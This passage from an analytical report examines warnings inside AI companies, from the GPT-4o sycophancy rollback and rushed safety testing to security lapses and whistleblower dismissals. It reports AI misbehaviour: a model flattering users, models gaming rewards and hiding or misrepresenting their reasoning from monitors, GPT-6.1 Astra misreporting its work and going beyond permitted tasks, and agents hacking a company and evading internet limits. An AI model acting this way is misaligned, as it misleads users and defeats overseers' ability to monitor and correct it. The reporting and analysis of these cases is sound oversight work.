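On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, which then powered ChatGPT, and four days later began withdrawing it. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put the number of people using ChatGPT each week at about 500 million. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is unusually frank about how the update went wrong.

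OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, and the weight of each affects the model's behavior. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

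A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs have weight $w$ and the main signal has weight $1 - w$, the totals are

$$R_{\text{honest}} = 0.8(1-w) + 0.5w, \qquad R_{\text{flattering}} = 0.6(1-w) + 0.9w$$

The honest answer scores higher at $w = 0.2$, by 0.74 to 0.66, but the flattering one scores higher at $w = 0.4$, by 0.72 to 0.68. The order flips at $w = 1/3$, so a modest change in the weights can make training reward flattery even though neither signal's score for either answer has changed.

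Before the launch, OpenAI checked the update in four ways. It ran automated tests on stored questions, which it calls offline evaluations. Experienced staff talked to the model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". OpenAI also ran safety evaluations, mostly for harm that a malicious user could do, and a bad result in these could block a launch. Finally, it ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those to the old one.

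OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers, however, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly call it sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and had researchers studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but none of its pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. It had to decide whether a few testers' impressions were enough reason to hold back the update despite the good results. It launched the update and later called this "the wrong call".

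The release reached all users on Friday 25 April. OpenAI watched the early reactions over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the worst of the behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### Why the numbers won

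The software developer Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to let automated tests and A/B tests overrule testers' impressions, or "vibe checks". A manager could easily make that mistake, because user ratings come from many people and produce a chart, while "it feels off" comes from a few people and doesn't tell anyone what to fix. OpenAI took the testers' impressions into account but hadn't settled how much they should count. Only some kinds of bad result could stop a launch. OpenAI had used its tests for problems such as hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block releases, and it had no test for sycophancy.

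The good A/B result was also weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings, and the A/B test also measured thumbs-up ratings, along with users' preferences and usage patterns. If people like being flattered, a flattering model will do well in both training and the test. A short test will also tend to miss harm that builds up over weeks. OpenAI admitted in its first statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

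Some more invented figures show how much weight the testers deserved. Say that one update in ten is seriously sycophantic. The A/B test comes out well for 80% of the other updates and, because people enjoy flattery, for 85% of the sycophantic ones. Testers feel uneasy about 15% of the other updates and 60% of the sycophantic ones. If the test looks good and the testers feel uneasy, and the two results are otherwise independent, the odds that the update is sycophantic are

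$$\frac{0.1}{0.9} \times \frac{0.85}{0.80} \times \frac{0.60}{0.15} \approx 0.47$$

which is a probability of about 32%. The good A/B result alone would have left it at about 11%, so it gives no reassurance on this point. The vague feeling triples the risk. With roughly one chance in three of a bad release, it would have made sense to wait a week and find out what was bothering the testers.

OpenAI promised to block launches over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even if A/B tests looked good and the only evidence against the model was someone's judgment. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It had barely mentioned this update because it expected users to notice little difference, so it also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

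These changes are sensible, but they don't settle how strong a tester's feeling has to be to stop a release. A tester could make that decision easier by attaching three or four answers that bothered her. Colleagues could then look for similar answers, and within a day or two they might be able to estimate how common they are.

### Rushed releases

GPT-4o had already caused an argument inside OpenAI before its original launch in May 2024. The company had promised the White House the previous summer that it would test new models rigorously, and GPT-4o was its first big chance to use a new protocol for catastrophic risks, such as help with building bioweapons. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that some members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the protocol to meet the launch date. Testers fitted the evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees. "We basically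 failed at the process," said one of the Post's three sources. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began.

A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, which ran the tests, told the Post that a week was enough, though he agreed that the timing was "squeezed". In April he had agreed on a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also held rehearsals and arranged for human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners" and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work.

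Both sides agree that the tests took a week and that the week was unpleasant. The employees expected GPT-4o to pass, but complained that OpenAI had treated the protocol as an afterthought. The fallback plan partly answers this complaint, because it allowed the company to act on a bad result without missing its launch date. But it would have helped only if the result was obviously bad. The team had warned the Safety Advisory Group, which advises OpenAI's leaders on test results, that the group would have little time to study them, and people in a hurry are more likely to miss an ambiguous result. More time on these tests wouldn't have prevented the sycophantic update a year later, because they were designed to detect catastrophic risks.

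After the launch, OpenAI promised to allow more time in future. But in April 2025, insiders told journalists that the company had cut safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative. They said that some dangerous capabilities had been discovered only two months into an earlier six-month testing period, and that testers had worked on earlier versions of the models OpenAI released. The Initiative relied on public sources and didn't ask the companies it covers to confirm such claims. If this one is accurate, staff complained about the 2024 schedule, received something close to an apology, and then had less time for testing.

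### Weak security

Warnings about security have taken the longest to have an effect. In a Reuters investigation that NDTV republished in November 2026, five people said some OpenAI employees were worried about security even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Those employees took their concerns to top executives and the board, and some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic.

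The employees argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive technical information fairly easily. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it. Three people also said that OpenAI did not regularly review the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes (closed-off computer environments) in which researchers test new models. Employees often modified these tools, and the changes were not always checked for security problems.

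In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He shared it with some board members after an outside hacker had broken into the company and taken details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only Slack channels that were open to the whole company, but much of the employees' complaint was that those channels were open so widely.

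Several incidents in 2026 made the warnings look well founded. In July, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached the code repository. The same summer, OpenAI's agents hacked into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. In October, US authorities charged an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he had also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. His lawyers didn't respond to Reuters. Limiting access to the code wouldn't have prevented the hiding of a recording device, but tighter limits on internal documents might have made his searches harder.

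OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann said the company is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in security, and that its recent actions showed the programme "doing its job". The company told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the main repository does not contain the model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. It also said it now regularly reviews its internal tools. In August 2026, according to one of Reuters' sources, the executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work. If so, that was a serious response, though it came nearly four years after the earliest warnings.

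Security warnings are probably easier to put off than warnings about outputs. A manager who restricts access slows everyone's research immediately, and if nobody breaks in, she can't show that the restriction helped. If she waits instead, there may be little sign that she was wrong, because a careful thief leaves no evidence that a journalist can reproduce, as they could a sexualised picture generated by a model.

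### Models that stay inside the company

By late 2026, some staff were objecting to the release of whole classes of models. Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, which were difficult or even impossible to control in tests. Some thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether.

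The sources gave two technical reasons. First, reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, including by getting round safety rules. Second, researchers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but according to the sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide this reasoning or write a misleading version for whoever is monitoring them. If so, testers are losing one of their best ways to spot problems.

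An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios, which published the article, that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. Neither spokesperson disputed that staff are worried. But the sources are anonymous and "many employees" could be a small part of either workforce, so it's hard to tell how many staff share the concern.

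Keeping such models private would stop the public from misusing them, but it would also stop the public from noticing their faults. Millions of users noticed within a weekend that GPT-4o had become sycophantic. If a model is never released, only the staff and contractors who work with it can notice that something is wrong.

By then OpenAI had already shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. The model was due in October 2026, but OpenAI cancelled its public release in late September. It was better than GPT-6 Astra at writing and at handling complicated jobs alone. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in some tests the model hadn't accurately disclosed what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond the task it had permission for without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it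 "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects. It had also done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

The fault was closely tied to the improvement OpenAI was trying to make. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that OpenAI had been trying to reduce "model laziness", in which a model stops before finishing a job. A model that pushes through obstacles is more useful, but some obstacles are limits the user wanted it to respect. OpenAI is investigating what went wrong and hopes to use the underlying model in later versions.

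In its account of the 2025 update, OpenAI conceded that its tests for deception rarely blocked a launch, and promised to change this. In 2026 deception helped to block one, which suggests the company kept at least part of its promise, though no public source links the two decisions. But Jain could support the case for stopping Astra with two evaluations in which the model had done worse, so it remains unclear whether a few uneasy testers could stop a launch when the evaluation results are good.

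Circumstances also made this decision easier than most. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market and was under heavy scrutiny after the Hugging Face incident. It had also just paused training of its most powerful models after an agent got around its internet restrictions, though Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that the company calls Astra a separate case.

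### Why these cases don't give a success rate

These cases are not a reliable guide to how often companies ignore warnings or how often warnings turn out to be right. A case usually becomes public because something went badly wrong or because an employee was frustrated enough to talk to a journalist. Newspapers don't report it when an engineer raises a false alarm and a colleague explains why it is false, or when she is right and her manager quickly fixes the problem.

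Suppose staff at AI companies give 1,000 serious warnings (an invented figure) in some period, and each warning's chance of becoming public depends on how it turns out.

| Warning | Number | Chance of becoming public | Public cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, and the company acts | 300 | 1% | 3 |
| Correct, and the company ignores it | 100 | 12% | 12 |
| Wrong | 600 | 0.5% | 3 |

In the 18 public cases, 15 of the warnings (83%) were correct, and the company ignored 12 of those 15 (80%). Both rates are higher than those for all warnings, of which only 40% were correct, and the company ignored a quarter of the correct ones. With other figures, the public cases could instead understate how often companies ignore warnings. If non-disclosure agreements and fear keep most ignored warnings secret, companies may be ignoring far more of them than anyone knows.

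The same caution applies to more systematic collections. The AI Whistleblower Initiative reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22, six with named whistleblowers and 16 with anonymous ones. It found that the company changed something in all six named cases. Those cases may not be typical, because a warning that changed nothing is less likely to make its author well known. The finding also counts a broad range of changes, including those in Jones's case, although Microsoft never took Copilot Designer off the market.

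OpenAI appears in six of the 16 anonymous cases, more than any other company, and in most of the cases described here. It may have ignored more warnings than its competitors, but journalists also watch it more closely, and it chose to publish its own account of the sycophancy failure. A company that withdrew a bad update without disclosing the problem would look better in this list.

To work out how often objections prove right, a company would have to record every serious one before each release, along with what managers decided and how the model later behaved. OpenAI could make a small start with GPT-4o. By May 2025 it had released five major updates to the model, but its account describes testers' unease about only one of them. If the testers had been just as uneasy about the other updates, and those caused no trouble, managers had some excuse for discounting their unease in April. If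 the testers had never felt that way before, managers should probably have stopped the launch.

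## What does speaking up cost an employee?

The testers who felt uneasy about the GPT-4o update told OpenAI before the launch, and there is no sign that doing so harmed them. Employees who press a warning further, or discuss it with people outside the company, risk much more. Some have lost their jobs, and one risked about $2 million. Nobody has measured how often this happens at AI companies. The evidence is a few cases, mostly at OpenAI and mostly disputed, and a study of whistleblowers in other industries.

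### Promises not to criticise the company

A non-disparagement agreement goes further than a non-disclosure agreement because it bars an engineer from criticising the company, even if her criticism is true and reveals nothing secret.

Until May 2024, OpenAI put a non-disparagement clause in the papers it gave departing staff. Those who broke it could lose their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. The AI Whistleblower Initiative cites a LessWrong post claiming that the clause bound more than 500 former employees for life. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign when he left in April 2024. The Initiative puts the equity he risked at about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, he quit because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as AI approached human-level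 ability, and he wanted to stay free to criticise it.

After the terms became public, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that the clause should not have been in its documents. OpenAI then dropped the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and released former staff from them, except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other.

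The threat could have done harm even though OpenAI never carried it out. A former employee with $2 million in shares who saw even a 5% chance of losing them would have faced an expected cost of $100,000 for one critical post.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced AI". They asked AI companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements against people who criticise them over risks, and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies to support open criticism and not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to give his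 name.

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* expressed sympathy for insiders who warn about problems that haven't happened yet, but observed that the harms from language models had so far been more funny than terrifying. The whistleblowers' letter asked for a right to warn but gave no specific warning, though people still under non-disclosure agreements could hardly have listed their evidence.

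### Unvested shares and employment at will

AI companies pay staff partly in shares that vest, or become theirs, over several years. Suppose an engineer is due to receive $4 million in shares, vesting evenly over four years, and her employer dismisses her after 18 months. She keeps $1.5 million and loses $2.5 million. If she thinks a complaint carries a 5% risk of dismissal, her expected loss is $125,000, compared with $87 for the labeller in the earlier example, though the engineer can better afford to lose money.

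The New York Times reported in September 2026, in an article reprinted by the Irish Times, that OpenAI and Anthropic both planned to sell shares to the public within a year. An employee who will soon be able to sell her shares has a strong reason to put off an argument until she has sold them, and by then the model she is worried about may already be in use.

Most American employees work "at will", so an employer can dismiss them for any reason the law doesn't forbid, or for no reason. An employee who sues has to show that the real reason was illegal, and most of the evidence is probably on the company's computers. California now protects some AI whistleblowers, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies.

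Leopold Aschenbrenner's case shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge a dismissal. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, the year after he wrote the memo about weak security. It also dismissed Pavel Izmailov, another researcher who had worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that the company accused both of leaking information, but that it wasn't clear what information they were accused of leaking.

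Zvi's *OpenAI #8* gives Aschenbrenner's account of his dismissal. Six months earlier, he had shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers after removing the confidential parts. OpenAI pointed to one line about planning for human-level AI in 2027–2028, although his team's publicly announced mission used the same dates. It also called him unforthcoming because he couldn't remember who had received the document. Aschenbrenner has said that OpenAI told him the security memo was a major reason for his dismissal, but OpenAI has denied that his concerns led to it.

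Both sides could be describing real events. Anyone who works with outside researchers for long enough will probably share something that breaks a strict reading of company policy. A company can look for such a lapse in order to remove a critic, but it may also dismiss someone for the lapse alone. The same question came up in February 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed a safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow AI erotica in ChatGPT. According to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, the company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false".

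### Colleagues and future employers

An engineer who loses her job at a frontier developer has only a few similar companies to apply to, and people at those companies may well know her old manager. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, describe the AI industry as relatively tight-knit and expect whistleblowers to face worse social consequences as a result. They quote Aschenbrenner's description of the San Francisco scene as a "weirdly-small circle" of researchers who work together during the week and socialise at weekends.

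Speaking up doesn't always end a career. Of the six named whistleblowers in the AI Whistleblower Initiative's collection, three founded organisations that work on AI accountability, and one still works for the company where he raised concerns. But Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, still can't find work, even though he won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation. A well-known researcher can perhaps move to a non-profit, but that might be harder for an engineer who specialises in making training runs cheaper.

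Loyalty can also keep people quiet. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him. Transformer reported that Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo and two other safety-minded employees appeared not to have signed. All four had left by May 2024. They may have left for the same reasons that they didn't sign, so their departures aren't evidence that anyone punished them. Still, being among the few who didn't sign must have been uncomfortable.

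Some employees stay quiet because they think they can make the company safer from inside and don't want to use up their influence on one objection. Others worry about looking foolish. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which lobbies for AI regulation, told the Times that people had long avoided speaking too publicly for fear of seeming alarmist.

An employee who doubts that a report will change anything will find all these costs harder to accept. Months before the Hugging Face hack, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to a letter from members of Congress, described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), the executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. A colleague who heard about that exchange would have had little reason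 to repeat the warning. If a report has an expected personal cost of $125,000 and a 50% chance of preventing a harm, the employee is in effect paying $250,000 to prevent it, or $2.5 million if the chance is 5%.

### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had parted ways with three researchers for mishandling sensitive information. All three, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, worked on safety. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, gives the fullest account of what led to the dismissals.

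Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack. METR is a non-profit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, and it had hired Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, to help read the agents' logs. Greenblatt had also drafted a proposal asking companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. Balesni circulated it inside OpenAI and later helped write a similar one. He said OpenAI had allowed him to discuss this second proposal with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Wang had signed a public letter calling for slower AI development.

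On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but showed less of its reasoning. OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of the researchers had set their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to delete automatically. A week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

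Each says that OpenAI gave a different reason.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | Researcher's reply | OpenAI's public position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, including through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job | Signal wasn't approved, but using it was not the only reason for the dismissals |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property | The mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluator |
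| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, and reported opening one message by mistake | The access itself was not a problem |

In its fullest statement, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), OpenAI alleged "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three researchers had described. The company said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was very forgiving of good-faith mistakes. It also said it agreed with the researchers that models' reasoning should stay open to monitoring. It told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

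The researchers say they gave no confidential information to anyone outside the company and received no written explanation for their dismissal. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Korbak thinks the cause was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni later sounded less certain about the motive. In The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, he says part of him wishes it had just been a badly run investigation by paranoid, sleep-deprived people.

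Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that three weak and different reasons, all given at the same hour, look like pretexts. They do look odd, particularly since OpenAI now says it had no problem with Wang's access to the email. But a single leak investigation can easily find different violations by different people, and OpenAI may have objected to something Wang did with the email rather than to her access. The company also has a legitimate interest in protecting its model designs. Even Anthropic, which has promised METR "employee-like access", told its staff not to discuss model architectures with METR.

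OpenAI still hasn't said publicly what information the three mishandled or who received it. Nobody has shown that any of them, or Greenblatt, was The Information's source. It's also unclear whether OpenAI would have dismissed other employees for using Signal in the same way. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, which is plausible, but OpenAI can't check what these messages contained. They may have included evidence of a leak or evidence that the researchers had been careful.

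Twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI on 29 October what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and requested answers by 13 November. None of the three appears to have sued, so no court has yet had reason to demand the evidence.

Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but points out that the assessors can't read the company's Slack messages and can speak only to certain staff. The three former employees consider this a retreat from Altman's promise in September to match Anthropic's plan to give evaluators employee-level access.

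Under one of the agreements, Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The restriction protects OpenAI from false claims, but it also means a nervous employee's account may never reach the public.

The dismissals could discourage warnings even if OpenAI's version is correct. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. OpenAI hasn't explained which conversations it forbids, so cautious employees may avoid even those it would have allowed. As Korbak has suggested, OpenAI could publish clear rules on what staff may tell auditors and which channels they may use. This could reduce the effect without OpenAI having to discuss the three cases. Koch (2026), in *The White House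 wants AI companies to police themselves*, takes the dismissals as a warning against self-regulation. That argument holds whatever OpenAI's motive was, because under self-regulation the company that investigates its critics also decides how much of the evidence others see.

### Thirty whistleblowers in other industries

Beri and Baker looked for patterns in older cases. They picked 30 whistleblowers at random from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an organisation that supports whistleblowers. The cases dated from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries, with intelligence and energy the most common. For each case, they spent 90 minutes to three hours reading interviews and news reports, and filled in 58 fields about the person, the wrongdoing and what happened afterwards.

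Many results are ranges because some facts were unknown. For example, retaliation was confirmed in 17 of the 30 cases, or 57%, and could not be ruled out in another three, which would raise the share to 67%.

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Suffered some form of retaliation | 57–67% |
| Suffered harassment | 27–37% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Received death threats | 13–23% |
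| Career suffered | 43–57% |
| Career changed little or not at all | 23–40% |
| Career benefited | 17–30% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Had at least a partly moral motive | at least 87% |
| Acted partly from a grudge | at least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |

Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside their organisation, but by their last report at least 83% had reported outside it. A company that hears a concern early therefore often has a chance to deal with it before the public finds out.

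A third of these people bore a grudge, yet all of them were on lists of notable whistleblowers and nearly all understood the general scope of the wrongdoing. These figures are useful for deciding which warnings to investigate. A manager who dismisses a warning because the engineer dislikes her boss may overlook a real danger, even if he is right about the grudge.

None of this measures AI companies directly. Even with a random sample of 30 whistleblowers, the true rate of retaliation could be anywhere between about 39% and 73%. Beri and Baker could also draw only on famous cases in which the report got through, which can distort the figure in either direction, as with the public cases at AI companies. They point out that fame almost certainly affects the figure for anonymity, since a successful anonymous whistleblower is unlikely to become well known.

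The people in the sample also differ from the three OpenAI researchers. Their median age was 44, and most worked for organisations with more than 10,000 employees. The researchers were 27, 28 and 32, and more of their pay probably depended on their employer's future share price.

Beri and Baker recommend paying whistleblowers a share of any penalty, as the American financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), does. The SEC pays between 10% and 30%. To recover her loss, the engineer with $2.5 million in unvested shares would need a penalty of at least $8.3 million if she received 30%, and $25 million if she received 10%. She also couldn't count on being paid. In the 2024 financial year, the SEC received about 24,980 tips and made awards to 47 people.

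### How many people stay silent?

In an October 2026 poll by Movchan Agency, a marketing agency, 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) also reports that 54% had done so more than once. When asked why, 42% mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40% mentioned fear of losing shares.

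The margin of error on the 82% would be about 7.5 percentage points if the agency polled 100 people, and about 2.4 if it polled 1,000. How the agency recruited respondents matters more than how many it polled. An "AI worker" could be a safety researcher at a frontier developer or someone who sells chatbots, and people with a grievance may be more willing to answer. The 82% is a reliable estimate for frontier developers only if the agency can show that its respondents resemble those companies' staff.

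The question itself also makes silence look more common than it may be. It covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so it would include an engineer who let an exaggerated sales claim pass. And it asked whether people had *ever* kept quiet. Suppose an engineer has had a concern in 20 meetings and had an 8% chance of staying silent each time. The chance that she stayed silent at least once is

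$$1 - 0.92^{20} \approx 0.81$$

and the chance that she did so more than once is about 48%. Both figures are close to the poll's. So a workforce that speaks up 92% of the time could produce nearly the same headline as one that hardly ever does. A better survey would ask people what they did the last time they had a serious safety concern.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has designed a more relevant survey with Coventry University. It is open only to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and covers what stops people from speaking up and how their companies assess concerns. The survey is anonymous, so it includes questions that only insiders should be able to answer, to screen out impostors. AIWI plans to publish a report on the results.

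The most frightened employees will still be hard to reach. AIWI promises not to collect metadata, but also says it monitors "metadata on survey completion" to catch false responses. AIWI may mean different things by "metadata" in each case, but an employee who has just seen colleagues hand over their phones might not risk answering.

### What lowers the cost

Anonymity reduces the risk of retaliation, but it can fail. Of the 30 whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied, only four sought anonymity, and two of those were later identified. AI companies have good tools for finding a source. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT that could read internal messages, emails and documents, and used it to compare news stories based on leaks with what particular employees had been able to see. If an article mentions a document that 40 people can open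 and a meeting that only five of them attended, the company can narrow its search to those five.

An anonymous source can better protect herself by leaving out details that few people know, but those details are often what would make her warning convincing. She can also report through a lawyer, who can answer follow-up questions without revealing her identity. Some whistleblowers instead give their names early. Beri and Baker suggest that this may deter retaliation, since everyone can then see what the employer does next.

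Legal advice is most useful before an employee says anything, even inside the company. A lawyer can tell her what her contracts forbid and which disclosures the law protects, and can help her avoid copying a document that would give the company a separate reason to dismiss her. The Initiative lists lawyers who advise AI staff for free. At least three of the six whistleblowers it names had legal support. Advice could also help an employee think clearly under stress. Beri and Baker cite a study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers in which half reported stress-related health problems, such as panic attacks and insomnia.

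Employees can also act together. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he said publicly that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". One former colleague wrote in a group chat that Coxon had only said what they had all been saying. Within days, safety researchers still working at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were posting their fears under their own names, and some staff urged executives to pause development. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. She asked people thinking of resigning to consider how they could use their leverage by staying.

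That leverage comes from how hard these employees are to replace. A commenter on *openai exodus*, a LessWrong post about the 2024 departures, thought investors would still want OpenAI's shares whatever it had done to former staff, but said that they wouldn't want to work there. Wiblin also thinks companies fear losing staff who decide their employer is behaving badly. Four days after Coxon's resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress. Altman had told employees that week that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. The staff's reaction may have contributed to both statements, but both companies were already under pressure over the Hugging Face hack.

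Employees are safer speaking up in a large group because a company can't easily dismiss everyone. Suppose it would dismiss five signatories of an open letter, chosen at random. With ten signatories, each has a 50% chance of losing her job. With 1,000, the chance is 0.5%, and the expected loss for the engineer with $2.5 million in unvested shares falls from $1.25 million to $12,500. The first few people to sign take most of the risk, so organisers could ask a lawyer to hold the names until, say, 200 people have signed.

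Real companies don't choose at random, however. Wang was one of more than a thousand people who signed the letter calling for slower development, and OpenAI dismissed her anyway, though it denies any connection. A large group also can't easily warn about a particular danger. If only a dozen people know that a safety test went badly, they can't gather a thousand signatures without telling a thousand people what the test found.

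## Do the companies' internal reporting channels work?

An engineer whose warning is too secret for an open letter can still use her company's internal reporting channel. Outsiders can't tell how often such reports get a danger fixed, because no frontier developer is known to publish regular figures on the reports it receives and how it responds. They can assess the written process at some companies, including OpenAI, which has published its policy, and Anthropic, which has published part of one.

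Most whistleblowers report the problem internally first. AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* (2025) cites SEC data showing that about three quarters of the people who won an award for a tip had first raised the problem within their organisation. Internal channels therefore matter, but the figure doesn't measure how well they work. It leaves out most of the successes, because an employee whose manager fixes the problem usually has no reason to go to the SEC.

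AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) adds that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had reported internally first. If these people are 75% of whistleblowers but 95% of those who suffer retaliation, their risk compared with everyone else's is

$$\frac{0.95/0.75}{0.05/0.25} \approx 6.3$$

The two percentages describe different groups of people, so comparing them gives only a rough guide. Part of the difference also exists because an employer can't punish someone for a report it hasn't heard about.

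### How a report travels at OpenAI

OpenAI (2026) sets out its process in a 13-page Raising Concerns Policy dated 12 January, which replaced a three-page version from 2024. The policy covers employees, interns, the "extended workforce" and anyone else who provides services to the company. It therefore probably covers a Project Lily reviewer, even though she works for OpenAI only indirectly, through a vendor and a recruitment firm.

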